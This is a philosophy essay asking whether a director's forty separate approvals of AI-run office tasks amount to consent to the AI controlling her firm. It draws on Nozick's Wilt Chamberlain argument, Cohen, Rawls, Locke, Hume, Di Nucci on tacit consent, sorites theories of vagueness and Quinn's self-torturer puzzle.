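People often leave conditions unspoken. A woman who lets her neighbour's builders park in her drive doesn't add that they may not also block her gate. Like Alice with cars, the director may have been willing to give up control of any of the tasks as long as she kept control of enough of the others.

The order of the director's approvals rules out many of these conditions. When she approved letting the AI choose suppliers, she knew it already paid the small invoices. Her approval can't have depended on its not paying them, or it would have been void from the moment she gave it. The two-world model leaves out the order of events, but the director's record includes it, and the only conditions it allows are about what was still to come when she gave each approval.

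Some of those are plausible. When the director handed over the invoices, a person wrote the monthly reports, and she may have assumed that a person always would. But she ended that arrangement herself with the fortieth handover. If a woman lends her car until Friday and then tells the borrower to keep it until Sunday, he is not breaking the original terms on Saturday, because she has changed them. The director can reply that the page about reports did not mention invoices, so she did not know she was changing the terms for invoices. That reply is fair if she did rely on a person writing the reports, and a good vendor would have asked her whether she did.

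A more general condition would be that the AI must not end up running the office. But if all forty consents carried that condition, they all lapsed at the same moment, and the AI no longer has permission even to pay small invoices, which the director has never minded. Her critics could reply that only the approval that went too far has lapsed. In that case, only that approval carried the condition, and the rest were unconditional, as the defender said.

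People can also invent conditions afterwards. On the intention account, an unspoken condition counts if she really had it in mind, but on Dougherty's evidential account, forty unqualified signatures are evidence against it. So an unspoken condition may explain what went wrong with a particular arrangement, such as the reports, but it is a poor explanation of what is wrong with the total.

### Whether she has a separate claim over the total

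Critics can instead grant that every consent was unconditional and ask which claims the director waived. For each of the forty handovers, she began with a claim that nobody make it without her approval, and she waived that claim by approving the handover. But she may also have had a claim that nobody transfer the running of her firm without her approval, and no page mentioned that claim.

If the seventeenth approval waived only $k_{17}$, whatever else was in place, then nothing in the total breaches any of the forty claims she waived, and no induction is needed to show that. But the defender's argument needs each new handover to leave her with no complaint at all. For that, she must have permitted whatever results from adding the new handover to the others. Reading that much into each approval assumes most of what the defender set out to prove.

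Agglomeration would not settle the matter either, because "and" can join things very loosely. In *Agglomeration of ‘Ought’*, a person who ran on Wednesday and thought on Thursday counts as having done "running and thinking". Consent to forty handovers joined by this kind of "and" is consent to a list, but $k_T$, if it exists, concerns what one system can do when it holds everything on the list at the same time.

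The main difficulty is whether $k_T$, a separate claim over the total, exists. A possible counterexample is a client who tells her broker on forty occasions to sell a fortieth of her original shares. At the end she has no shares left, and it would be odd for her to complain that she never approved selling them all. The total is an ordinary sum that she could easily follow, and the last sale had no effect beyond disposing of another fortieth. She seems to have no separate claim over the total.

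Suppose a doctor prescribes a patient a blood thinner in March and a daily painkiller in May, and she agrees to both. Either drug alone would be safe for her, but together they make her bleed. She attached no conditions to her consent because none occurred to her, yet she still has a complaint against the doctor. That complaint is partly about missing consent, though a defender might say it is only about bad advice. The doctor owed her that advice partly because taking the two drugs together was her decision, and nobody had asked her to make it.

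The director's case is more like the patient's than the client's. She objects to having one system choose, pay and report, not to the number of tasks it handles. She has no objection to any of the tasks separately, so her objection to the combination is not the sum of her objections to each task.

On Manson's explanation of the Scottish syringe, a combination of handovers needs her separate consent only if it requires her permission in its own right. Nobody needs her permission to have the same system both draw up the rota and order the paper, but they do need it to take over the running of the firm from her, whether in one step or in forty. Without this limit, an office would be impossible to run, because forty handovers form more than a trillion combinations of two or more ($2^{40} - 41$), and each would need its own permission.

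It is also unclear whether and when the vendor breached the claim. He had her permission for each thing he switched on. Any breach must have occurred at whichever handover finally transferred control to the AI, and it may be impossible to identify that handover. This makes it harder to blame the vendor for any particular act, though it does not give him the permission he lacked. On balance, a separate claim is a better answer to the unconditional-consent argument than an unspoken condition, because it keeps all forty approvals valid and explains why the total can trouble her even though no single handover did.

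### The principal who watches the running total

The director read her pages one at a time. A more careful owner might keep a running list of every task the AI has taken over, noting which ones work together. Before giving the fortieth approval, she reads the whole list, sees that the AI will now report on its own purchases, and approves.

She can't plead an unspoken condition about anything on that list, since she knew the facts and went ahead. She may also have waived $k_T$. If the fortieth handover puts the AI in control of the office, and she approves it knowing that it will, then the transfer of control is part of what she approved. She can no longer appeal to the opacity of consent, because she has connected the handover with the transfer of control.

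It is still doubtful that the last approval covers the whole handover. Knowing about the earlier handovers is different from permitting them, and her approval can't permit much more than her refusal would have prevented. If she had refused, humans would have kept doing the monthly reports, but the AI would have gone on running the other 39 tasks. She might even think that handing over the 39 was a mistake and that, with so much gone already, the reports may as well go too. She would then have consented to handing over the reports and the control that comes with them, but not retroactively to the rest.

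She may not need to if she watched from the start. Suppose the list was on the wall from the first month and the AI took control of the office at the thirty-first handover. Then she saw that coming too, and approved it at the time. Whichever combination needed her permission, she could see that it was being completed when she approved its last handover. Her record still contains no comparison between the total and running the office without the AI. But a critic would be wrong to say that nobody asked this owner about the combinations, and she has little to complain of about the total.

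All this depends on how good her list is. A list of forty tasks is easy to keep, but to list the combinations that matter, someone has to look through 780 pairs of tasks and know what to look for. She also has to keep the list up to date, because the same forty tasks can give the AI more control if the vendor improves the system or the last employee who knew the suppliers retires. After the fortieth handover, she has only the AI's own reports to check the list against.

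## Whether fair steps or silence can stand in for consent to the total

Even if the director's forty approvals don't combine into consent to the total, her vendor has two defences left. He can say that a total built up by fair steps doesn't need anyone's consent, or that she did consent, because she could have left in any month and chose to stay.

### Just steps from a just start

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known version of the first defence in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues for a state that does little more than protect people and enforce their contracts. His principle is that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just".

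Nozick's example is the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. It starts with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is fair, such as equal shares for everyone. Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of every home ticket, and the fans drop the money into a separate box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, so he ends up with 250,000 dollars, more than anyone else has. But each fan was entitled to her 25 cents and chose to give it to Chamberlain when she could have spent it on sweets or the cinema, and Nozick asks how the result could be unjust.

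Nozick compares just transfers to valid rules of inference. Just transfers preserve justice, however many there are, in the same way that valid steps of reasoning preserve truth. But he notes a difference. A conclusion is true if it could be validly derived from true premises, even if nobody has derived it, whereas just steps make a distribution just only if people actually took them. A vendor who took over an office overnight could not defend himself by showing that the owner would have approved the same thing in forty stages.

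The director's vendor did go through the stages. The director owned the firm at the start, when the AI did nothing, and she freely approved every change after that. If Nozick's principle applies to control as well as to money, the total is just. The director gave up less than the fans did, because she still owns everything and can in principle ask for the tasks back.

Nozick claims that nobody has a complaint of injustice, and for that it is enough that each fan consented to her own payment. His argument doesn't supply the missing $C(T)$, and it doesn't need to. No fan agreed that Chamberlain should have 250,000 dollars, and Nozick doesn't claim that any of them did. He also doesn't claim that the result is good for the fans or that they won't regret it.

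Later in the book, Nozick tells a story in which people sell particular rights over themselves, such as the right to decide whom they may buy services from. By the end, everybody owns a share in everybody else, and together they hold the sweeping powers of a modern state. He meant to make such a state look unattractive, but in his story people reach it without violating anyone's rights. Anyone who holds the principle should therefore expect to have to accept some alarming totals.

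### What the fans agreed to

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), the philosopher G. A. Cohen set out to refute Nozick's Chamberlain example, which he regarded as Nozick's major argument against socialism. His first point, as the blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) explains it, is that someone willing to pay 25 cents to see Chamberlain play may not be willing for Chamberlain to have the money. Fans who grew up in an equal society may value equality a good deal, and may think a season of basketball isn't worth creating a new class of rich people.

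Nozick can partly answer this by noting that the box has Chamberlain's name on it, so every fan knows where her money goes. But she can't tell from the box what the other 999,999 fans are doing, and the inequality comes from all the payments together. Even a fan who foresees the result has little reason to stay at home, since she would miss the game and Chamberlain would be only 25 cents poorer. So all the fans might pay him even if they would all prefer a society in which nobody did. Cohen's remedy is a tax that the citizens vote for, which lets them enjoy the basketball and keep differences in wealth within limits they accept.

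The director had no such coordination problem. Only her approval mattered, so she could have stopped at any handover without waiting for anyone else. But she was less able than the fans to foresee the total. Anyone can multiply 25 cents by the size of a crowd, whereas she could not have worked out from her pages how the tasks would interact.

Cohen's second point is about people who take no part in the exchange. Nozick says that their shares have not changed. Cohen replies that a share's value to its owner lies in what it lets him do, which depends partly on how much other people hold. One reason to limit what anyone may hold, however fairly he got it, is to stop him gaining too much power over others. The director's bookkeeper approved none of the handovers. She has the same desk and salary as before, but when she wants to query a bill, the same system has both chosen the supplier and paid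 it.

Cohen's first point shows that the fans didn't consent to the result, which Nozick can grant. To show that the result is unjust, Cohen needs a further claim, such as that nobody may hold that much power over others. The director's critics are in the same position. They can say that she never agreed to the total, but to answer Nozick they also have to explain why the total needed her agreement or why it is wrong without it. If she has a right to approve any transfer of the running of her firm, that right would explain why her agreement was needed.

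### How fair agreements can undermine fairness

Another objection holds even if everyone foresaw where the steps would lead. John Rawls, in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), argues that justice is first of all about how a society's main institutions, including its constitution, property law, economy and the family, fit together. One of his reasons is that agreements are fair only under certain conditions. For example, the parties need reasonable alternatives, and neither should be at the other's mercy. Many agreements, each fair when made, can gradually destroy those conditions. Wealth can collect in a few hands without anyone cheating, leaving later agreements to be made between people with many options and people with hardly any.

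Rules against force and fraud won't prevent this, because every agreement along the way complies with them. Rawls therefore wants a second set of rules, such as taxes on inheritance, to keep the background conditions fair over time. He later gave the example of the basketball draft, in which the teams that finished lowest choose first among the new players and the champions choose last. The league has this rule because it wouldn't stay worth watching if winning teams kept getting stronger, not because anyone thinks the champions cheated.

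If Rawls is right about what makes agreements fair, Nozick's principle may be true and still not reach the total. Write $J_n$ for "the situation after $n$ steps is just" and $B_n$ for "the conditions for a fair next step hold after $n$ steps". What the principle then provides is

$$J_n \wedge B_n \wedge (\text{step } n+1 \text{ involves no force or fraud}) \rightarrow J_{n+1}$$

It does not provide $B_{n+1}$. Similarly, every legal move in chess leads to a legal position, but a series of legal moves can leave a player with no moves left.

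Rawls was writing about whole societies, which people mostly enter by birth, and he did not offer his principles for every other subject. A woman who buys office software under commercial law has far more protection than a citizen whose society has become unfair. But in her case too, fair steps could undermine the conditions that made them fair. Whether that happened in her office depends on the facts.

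Rawls's more familiar objection to free markets is that they let morally arbitrary factors affect how much people have. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?*, an article in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, defends Nozick's example against that objection and against the complaint that Chamberlain owes society for using its infrastructure. Neither defence helps with the erosion of background conditions, which would be a problem even if nobody's wealth depended on luck.

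### Nozick's best answer

Nozick's strongest reply to his critics is that, to preserve equal shares, the state would have to stop fans from giving Chamberlain their money or keep taking it back from him afterwards. Rawls thinks this exaggerates the interference, since people can plan around taxes they know about in advance. But the reply has particular force in the director's case, because any rule that prevented the total would have had to overrule at least one of her decisions about her own firm, and it isn't obvious who would be entitled to do that.

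Nozick could add that no transaction would ever be final if people's ignorance of the combined result could undo the steps that led to it. Chamberlain could not safely spend his money until he had asked a million people whether they objected to his wealth. A supplier who had filled forty orders in good faith could find all of them invalidated because the customer never meant to become so dependent on him.

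Nozick also limits the principle, agreeing that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world. If every waterhole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he bought it honestly. So Nozick can object to some totals without asking whether anyone consented to them. The director's situation is different while other vendors sell similar systems and she can still hire people. It would be closer to the desert case if only one vendor could run her office and that vendor knew it.

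Together these replies are a good answer to the claim that the vendor must have wronged the director because she didn't foresee the total. They are less effective against Rawls. Nozick's steps have to be free choices, so he needs to explain how free a choice is when earlier steps have removed the alternatives. The vendor's other defence also depends on whether there were alternatives, because staying can count as consent only if leaving was possible.

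### Staying as a form of consent

John Locke made the classic case that staying counts as consent in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He holds that express agreement makes someone a full member of a society, but that anyone who owns or enjoys anything within a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This applies whether they own land there, take lodgings for a week or merely travel along the highway.

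This argument suits the vendor better than any claim about combining approvals. By being there, the traveller consents to the laws as a body rather than one at a time, so tacit consent is collective from the start. If the director tacitly consents by using the AI every working day, she may be consenting to the whole arrangement.

Locke also allows people who have consented only tacitly to withdraw that consent. A landowner, for example, can sell his land and join another commonwealth. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that few people can do this. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice about leaving his country. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. In Hume's view, that man does not freely consent to the captain's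 authority by staying on board.

The director was awake when she came aboard, so she is more like a woman who boards a boat in harbour and agrees forty times to go another hundred metres out, although she can swim only two and a half kilometres. While she can still swim back, her staying aboard is some evidence that she is content to be there, but after that it shows only that she doesn't want to drown. She is partly to blame for her position, which may be a reason not to blame the captain, but that doesn't make her staying a form of consent.

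Hume's objection therefore counts against the vendor only from some point on. To find that point, we need to know what makes it really possible to leave or object.

### Silence when objecting is possible

Di Nucci, in *Consent ain’t anything*, offers the most useful test. He argues that consent is neither an attitude, as O'Neill thinks, nor an action. A person consents to something if she doesn't dissent from it and dissent was accessible to her. Access is also necessary, so someone who had no real chance to object has not consented, whatever she felt about it. Write $A(x)$ for "dissent from $x$ was accessible to her" and $D(x)$ for "she dissented from $x$", and the view comes to

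$$C(x) \leftrightarrow A(x) \wedge \neg D(x)$$

Put $T$ in place of $x$, and this could supply the missing $C(T)$ without any approval of the total.

Di Nucci starts from a case Simmons invented. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. If nobody speaks, and everyone was awake and heard him, they have all consented to the change. Simmons requires consent to be intentional, but Di Nucci thinks people also consent to things they have formed no view on. On his view, someone who ignores an email about a small change to her bank's terms has consented to it out of indifference. Default settings in AI products rely on much the same kind of silence.

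Di Nucci thinks people can also consent to more than they meant to. A man uploads photographs for five friends to see, and the site makes them visible to a much larger group. If the site had told him how it worked and the result was obvious, Di Nucci thinks he consented to the larger audience too, even though he never thought about it. The vendor can use this argument against the director. He had told her about every task, and an AI with forty of them is obviously running most of the office.

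But Di Nucci also says that "we don't consent to just anything". A householder who lets a plumber mend her boiler has no idea what he will do to it, and normally consents to whatever the repair requires. If the work turns out to be unusually complicated or expensive, though, the plumber is expected to ask again, which the vendor never did.

Di Nucci sets out several conditions for access to dissent when a country introduces an opt-out system for organ donation. The person must be able to understand the information, the authorities must have made a reasonable effort to inform her, and she must have had a reasonable time to respond. Violence, fear and poverty can also take access away. In his example, Anna and Lena read about the new system on a Sunday evening. Anna decides that she approves, while Lena wants to read more first. Both die in a car crash the next morning. Di Nucci concludes that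 neither of them consented, not even Anna, because people had not yet had enough time to decide.

Some people will think silence is too weak to count as consent at all. Few would accept it as consent to surgery or sex, however easy it was to object. Di Nucci answers that the standard of access varies with the context and can be much stricter for a serious medical procedure than for obeying the law. Running someone's firm presumably calls for a fairly strict standard as well.

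A harder problem is that objecting can itself be a burden. Di Nucci values silence as evidence of how much a person's preferences matter to her, since she would have spoken up if she had minded enough. But her silence shows only that she minds less than she would mind the burden of objecting. She can't mind very much if objecting would take only a morning, but if it would lose her half a year's profit, she may mind a great deal and still say nothing.

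### When the director could no longer go back

The director can easily object to one more handover by refusing it. To object to the total, she has to take back the tasks that the AI already has. The contract allows this in any month, but whether she can do it depends on who is left in the office and what they still know.

Suppose her firm could survive about six weeks with a half-working office before losing customers it couldn't replace. Going back is a real option as long as the staff could take over all the AI's tasks within that time. The office might then change as follows.

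| After handover | Month | Who could do the AI's work | Weeks to take everything back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The bookkeeper, who paid the small invoices until last week | Less than 1 |
| 17 | 10 | The bookkeeper and the purchasing clerk, both still in practice | 2 |
| 25 | 15 | The same two people, but the clerk has placed no orders for five months | 5 |
| 26 | 16 | The bookkeeper alone, because the clerk has left | 14 |
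| 40 | 24 | The bookkeeper, who has no recent reports except the AI's | 20 |

The twenty-sixth handover let the AI answer suppliers' emails. That was the last substantial part of the purchasing clerk's work, so he found another job, and the director saw no reason to replace him. The page about emails was accurate but did not mention the clerk. When he left, the firm lost most of what it knew about its suppliers, the time needed to go back rose from five weeks to fourteen, and withdrawal stopped being a real option.

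She still has some ways out. She could hire a new clerk and take the tasks back over a year, which is an easier exit than Hume's peasant had. She could also change vendors, though that would only put another AI in charge of the same forty tasks. But dissent that takes a year and a new salary is much harder than simply refusing, and a few months of silence after the clerk left are weak evidence of consent.

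The timing makes this worse for the vendor. The director could have gone back until month fifteen, but the AI held only 25 tasks then, and her silence could not have been consent to a total that didn't yet exist. The total has existed only since month twenty-four, eight months after going back stopped being practical, so she has never had a real way out of it.

Her silence may still establish more consent than her approvals alone could. For most of the first fifteen months, she knew which tasks the AI had and could have taken them back in a few weeks, but didn't. On Di Nucci's view, she may well have consented to much of $T_{25}$, the arrangement after the twenty-fifth handover, including the obvious combination of one system both choosing suppliers and paying them. The case for her consent is weaker for combinations that nobody had pointed out to her, because the vendor had made no reasonable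 effort to inform her about them.

### Approvals after exit is lost

The director gave fourteen more approvals after the clerk left. Cohen's work suggests that these may still count, even if she had no choice by then. According to a class handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that a person can be forced to do something and still do it freely. For example, a man who has missed every other bus is forced to take the last one home, but he still gets on it freely. If Cohen is right, a free exchange doesn't guarantee that the person had an acceptable alternative, and Nozick would need something stricter than freedom to make a transfer just.

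Nozick thinks that whether a choice is voluntary depends on how the alternatives disappeared. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and all rank the other sex in the same order. The most desirable two marry each other, then the next two, and so on. The last woman and the last man can marry each other or stay single. Neither may like the choice much, but Nozick holds that if they marry they do so voluntarily, because the others acted within their rights. The purchasing clerk likewise had a right to change jobs, and the director had a right not to replace him. By Nozick's test, her last fourteen approvals were voluntary.

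Her approvals were free as approvals of particular tasks. She could still have refused to hand over the monthly reports, for example, even after losing the clerk.

But those approvals are much weaker evidence of her attitude to the total. At the seventeenth handover she could have refused the new task and taken back the previous sixteen, with about two weeks of trouble, so her going ahead was some evidence that she preferred the AI's growing role to none. After the twenty-sixth handover she was choosing between more AI and the same amount. She could still have run the office without it in theory, but she couldn't realistically go back, so her approvals reveal little about whether she wanted to. Her silence had already stopped counting as consent to the total, and her last fourteen approvals can't make up for that.

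If the page about emails had warned her that the clerk would probably leave and that she could not then easily go back, her "yes" would have been consent to giving up that option. People knowingly make such choices when they sell a house or close a branch. She could hardly complain later that she was stuck, but she still would not have consented to whatever the vendor proposed afterwards.

The position is also different if she is penalized for refusing the next handover, which could easily happen in a real office. Suppose that in month twenty the vendor, knowing that she can't leave, says he will double his fee unless she lets the AI write the reports. Simmons's conditions for voluntary consent exclude exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage, and this looks like both. It is also the situation that worried Rawls, because the fair steps of the first sixteen months gave the vendor the power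 to make an unfair one. Nozick would have trouble defending it too if no other vendor could do the job, since the vendor would be like someone who owns the last waterhole and charges others to use it.

The fortieth approval did a different kind of damage, because after it the owner would mostly depend on the AI to tell her when there was something to object to. That would be true even if she had kept her clerk and could have taken everything back in two weeks.

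## Why no single handover seems to give control away

If the director says she never agreed to lose control of her firm, the vendor can ask at which of the forty handovers she lost it. She will struggle to name one. She didn't lose it by handing over the small invoices or the weekly rota, and she had already handed over nearly everything else before the monthly reports. The vendor can then argue that she never lost control, so her consent to losing it wasn't needed.

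Suppose she is in control as long as she can in practice set the firm's aims, challenge decisions and change the arrangement. Write $K(n)$ for "she is in control after $n$ handovers". The argument is then

$$K(0)$$

$$K(n) \rightarrow K(n+1) \quad \text{for every } n \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 39$$

$$\text{so } K(40)$$

Nobody disputes $K(0)$, since at that point the AI does nothing. According to the conditional premise, one more handover never takes control away from someone who still has it. This looks hard to deny, because anyone who denies it seems to have to tell the vendor which handover took control away. Applying the premise forty times gives $K(40)$. The same argument can be made about consent. One approval was enough for consent to the first handover. If $n$ approvals are enough for consent to everything the AI controls after $n$ handovers, then $n+1$ are surely enough after one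 more, so forty are enough for consent to the total.

This is a sorites argument, named after the Greek word for a heap. Elson sets out the original version in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Its premises are that 10,000 grains of sand form a heap and that removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, and its conclusion is that five grains form a heap. Philosophers call the second premise a tolerance principle.

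Something must be wrong with the vendor's argument, because it works equally well in reverse. An owner who has handed over every decision and signed away her right to cancel has clearly lost control. Giving back one small task, such as ordering the paper, never restores control to someone who has lost it. If tasks are given back one at a time until the AI does nothing, it follows that she still lacks control of the office.

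The director can also reply more directly that handovers, unlike grains of sand, are not all alike. With the twenty-sixth, she lost the purchasing clerk and any quick way to reverse the handover, and the fortieth left her dependent on the AI's own reports. If either step ended her control, the tolerance principle is false at that step, and she can name the handover.

But another owner might have no such step. Her clerk might have gone down to four days a week, then three, while the vendor split each handover into five smaller ones. After 200 changes, none of which stood out, she could end up in exactly the same position as the director.

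### What theories of vagueness say about the line

According to epistemicism, the smoother record still contains a sharp line. One particular change ended the owner's control, so the tolerance principle is false at that step, but nobody can find out which step it was. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. The line's position depends on how people use the word "control", and differences in usage too small to detect would have moved it, so anyone who named the right step would have been lucky. On this view, the approvals stopped being enough at one definite change, and neither the owner nor the vendor could have known it at the time. Most people find it hard to believe that the ordinary use of a word sets such a precise line.

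Supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, holds that the way people use "in control" doesn't settle exactly where control ends. They could draw the line in several admissible ways, as long as they get the clear cases right. Suppose that for an office with forty handovers, they could draw it anywhere between the twentieth and the thirty-fifth. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible line, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "she is in control after ten handovers" is true, "she is in control after thirty-eight" is false, and "she is in control after twenty-seven" is neither. The tolerance principle is false, because every admissible line puts the end of her control at some handover.

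Oddly, it follows that "some handover ended her control" is true, although we cannot truly say of any particular handover that it ended her control. A supervaluationist would tell the vendor that the approvals were enough to keep her in control after the tenth handover but not after the thirty-eighth, and that his question has no more exact answer.

Degree theories let a statement be partly true. Suppose "she is in control" has degree of truth 1 at the start and 0 after forty handovers, and loses the same amount each time, which is 0.025. On a widely used rule that comes from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by however much less true its second half is than its first. Each step of the argument therefore has degree

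$$1 - 0.025 = 0.975$$

Each step is nearly true, which explains why the vendor's premise is so persuasive. But each falls 0.025 short of full truth, and forty such shortfalls add up to 1. The degree theorist objects to treating a nearly true premise as true and using it forty times. On this view, the approvals became slightly less adequate with each handover, and there was no single handover at which they stopped being enough.

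The numbers are the weak point, because nobody believes that the owner's degree of control after twenty-three handovers is 0.425 rather than 0.45. The vendor also has to either switch the next task on or wait, and he can't partly ask her permission.

### What a missing line leaves open

As Elson notes, epistemicists and those who think the line is indeterminate agree that the tolerance principle is false, however compelling it seems. A degree theorist would say only that it is less than completely true. On any of these theories, the vendor cannot infer $K(40)$ from the lack of a clear line, just as we cannot infer that a man of fifty is a child from the fact that nobody can name the minute at which a child becomes an adult.

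The director's failure to name a handover that gave control away shows, at most, that any loss of control was gradual. Whether she lost control depends on the combined effect of the handovers. She can still set aims, but she can't take the tasks back in time to save the firm, and she can hardly check the AI's work. She therefore seems to have lost most of her control, even if she can't say when.

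Critics of the AI would be making just as bad an argument if they said that her control must have ended early because nobody can find the handover at which it ended. An owner who has handed over ten routine tasks and could take them back in a week is still in control, even if she is moving toward the director's position.

The theories give the vendor a partial excuse, because at each handover he had no way of knowing that it was the one that mattered. But he could have known when he was in the doubtful stretch and asked her then. By the thirty-eighth handover, he could also have known that he was past it. People can draw a line by decision, as they do with speed limits, but drawing one later does not show whether her approvals were enough at the time.

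### The Tale of the Slave

In "The Tale of the Slave", from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick describes a master who changes how he controls his slaves step by step. At first, a slave is at the mercy of a brutal master. The master then beats him only for breaking stated rules, later treats all his slaves by fair criteria, and eventually requires only three days' work a week. Next he lets them work for wages wherever they like, as long as they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He can still call them back in an emergency, change the fraction and forbid dangerous pastimes.

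The master then lets his 10,000 other slaves decide such matters by vote. They let the remaining slave join their discussions, and later promise to look at his ballot if they ever tie, but they never have. Finally they count his vote with theirs. Nozick asks which transition made this no longer the tale of a slave.

The tale fails as a sorites, as any other sorites does. Someone could start with the last stage, where the man's position resembles an ordinary voter's, and argue back by the same steps that he is free in the first. But Nozick may have had a better argument in mind. In every stage, other people decide what the man may do and how much of his wages they take. If that is what makes someone a slave, he is still one at the end, whether the steps were small or large. Nozick's critics would have to argue that slavery depends on something that did change, such as the beatings or the lack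 of any say.

The vendor can also argue from a feature that stayed constant. After every handover, the director still owned the firm and could cancel in any month. If control consists of those powers, she never lost it, and he doesn't need the sorites. This argument is weak because she kept her right to cancel but became less able to use it. By month twenty-four, that right was rather like the slave's ballot, which the others had promised to count in a tie but had never needed to open.

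### The self-torturer

A person can lose control without any identifiable handover at which she loses it. How a sensible person could prefer every step towards something she would have refused at the start is a different puzzle. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives the standard example.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may advance the dial by one setting and receive 10,000 dollars, but he can never turn it back. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, though he can between settings that are far apart. He can check this because at the start of each week he may try any settings he likes before the dial returns to its place. At 1,000 he has ten million dollars and would gladly give it all back to be rid of the pain. White (2015) points out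 in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that the pain at any moment need not be extreme, since he will probably have it for the rest of his life.

If $\prec$ means "is less preferred than", his preferences go round in a circle:

$$0 \prec 1 \prec 2 \prec \dots \prec 1000 \prec 0$$

Such preferences are irrational under standard theories of rational choice, yet each of them looks sensible. Most people would accept a change they can't feel for $10,000, and most would refuse a lifetime of pain for $10 million. People who smoke, overeat or stay up late are often in a similar position, since one more cigarette or one more page hardly ever determines whether they end up ill or tired.

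The director would be in the self-torturer's position if she preferred each handover to stopping where she was, yet would give up all the savings to have her old office back. Nothing in her record shows that she has these preferences, but some owner will. The cases differ in two ways that matter for consent. The self-torturer knows the whole series in advance and can sample the end of it in any week, whereas the director could not try out $T_{30}$ in month three because nobody yet knew what it would contain. But unlike him, she could have reversed her handovers until month fifteen.

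### Whether the steps can really be equal

One response is that the self-torturer is wrong to think that no single step adds pain. Richard Chappell argues in his blog post *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) that if each setting felt exactly like the next, then setting 0 would feel exactly like setting 1,000, which it doesn't. Some settings must therefore be more painful than the ones just below them, even though the self-torturer can't tell them apart. If he can weigh pain against money, some setting is the best trade, and he has the ordinary problem of not knowing which one.

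In the comments, Chappell adds that the man could detect some of these differences indirectly. If he can tell setting 3 from setting 1 but not from setting 2, then 2 must differ from 1. Another commenter replies that the steps could be too small to detect even this way, and that the man might reasonably care only about differences he could somehow detect.

*Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, discusses a statistical version of the objection from Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" otherwise, and the next one "slightly painful" only 96% of the time. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the extra pain will stop being worth the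 money.

Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle arises even when people can feel each difference. Someone might just as naturally accept a slight but noticeable pain for a large sum and still refuse agony for any sum. They also describe a case with no hidden turning point, in which each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice is then like the one before, so if a smoker with stable preferences should accept one cigarette, she should accept them all. Standard theory seems to leave her only two rational policies, always smoking or never smoking, yet it is hard to believe that smoking a few and then stopping would be irrational.

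The director's handovers partly fit both patterns. If each carries its own small risk, her choices resemble the smoker's. But each handover also creates more new pairs of tasks than the last, so the steps are not equal. One handover may have done her more harm than good, even though its page looked like all the others.

That would make one of her approvals a mistake about her own interests, but people can consent to what isn't good for them. The mistake would affect whether she consented only if the difference she didn't notice needed her separate permission, and a small extra risk in the rota probably doesn't.

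### Making a plan and keeping to it

Quinn's solution is for the self-torturer to decide at the start where he will stop, and then to stop there. To choose a setting, he can compare settings far enough apart that the differences are clear. In an example White takes from Erik Carlson's version, the man compares only 0, 50, 100 and so on. He prefers 300 to every setting before it, but 350 is definitely worse than some earlier setting, so he plans to stop at 300.

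When he reaches 300, he will prefer 301. Quinn holds that a reasonable plan remains binding if the planner correctly foresaw the facts, including what he would later prefer. The man knew he would want to go on, so that desire gives him no reason to change the plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that this is right. Someone who plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and can't feel any difference, so it is hard to say what she has done wrong. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, answers that a resolution is meant to withstand exactly the temptation that the person expected. She can deliberately go past 25 only by reconsidering her resolution because of that temptation, which is a bad way to respond to her reasons, even if she likes the result better.

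White's objection is more damaging. Suppose the self-torturer makes no plan, assumes that he will stop in time, and goes to setting 1,000. He has clearly gone wrong, but he has broken no plan, so a theory about keeping plans doesn't explain how. Failing to plan isn't his main mistake, because he would have avoided that mistake if he had happened to stop at a sensible setting without a plan.

The director had no stopping plan either. Suppose she had told the vendor in the first month that she would never hand over more than 25 tasks, and then approved the twenty-sixth. She may have been irrational by Quinn's standard, but her approval would still have permitted that handover, since people can change their minds, even foolishly. The vendor would have been much less entitled to treat it as permission for anything like the total, because her earlier statement would have been good evidence against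 that. He should have asked whether she still meant it.

### Sensible steps in a bad pattern

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the trouble comes from what they call vague projects, which are aims that nobody completes at any definite moment. When someone writes a book, for example, no particular hour of work is necessary, and on a given Sunday it may be better to read the newspaper. But a writer who always chose the newspaper would never finish. The project requires her to work often enough, and it permits her to work at a particular moment even when something else would be better for that moment alone.

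The self-torturer has the project of living relatively free of pain. This project permits him to stop but doesn't require him to do so at any particular setting, and he fails at it if he never stops. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality, because the pattern of choices is irrational even if no single choice in it is.

Their account can also explain why a single offer differs from a series. In one example, a man with chronic back pain is offered 100,000 dollars for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He should take the money, because nobody will offer him a second injection. In another, a self-torturer forgets each week that he has turned the dial before and doesn't expect another offer. He seems rational throughout, even if he ends up in agony.

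Each decision to hand something over to AI can be sensible even when the decisions together are not. An owner who wants to run her own firm may therefore refuse a handover that would save money, without having to show that this particular one would do harm.

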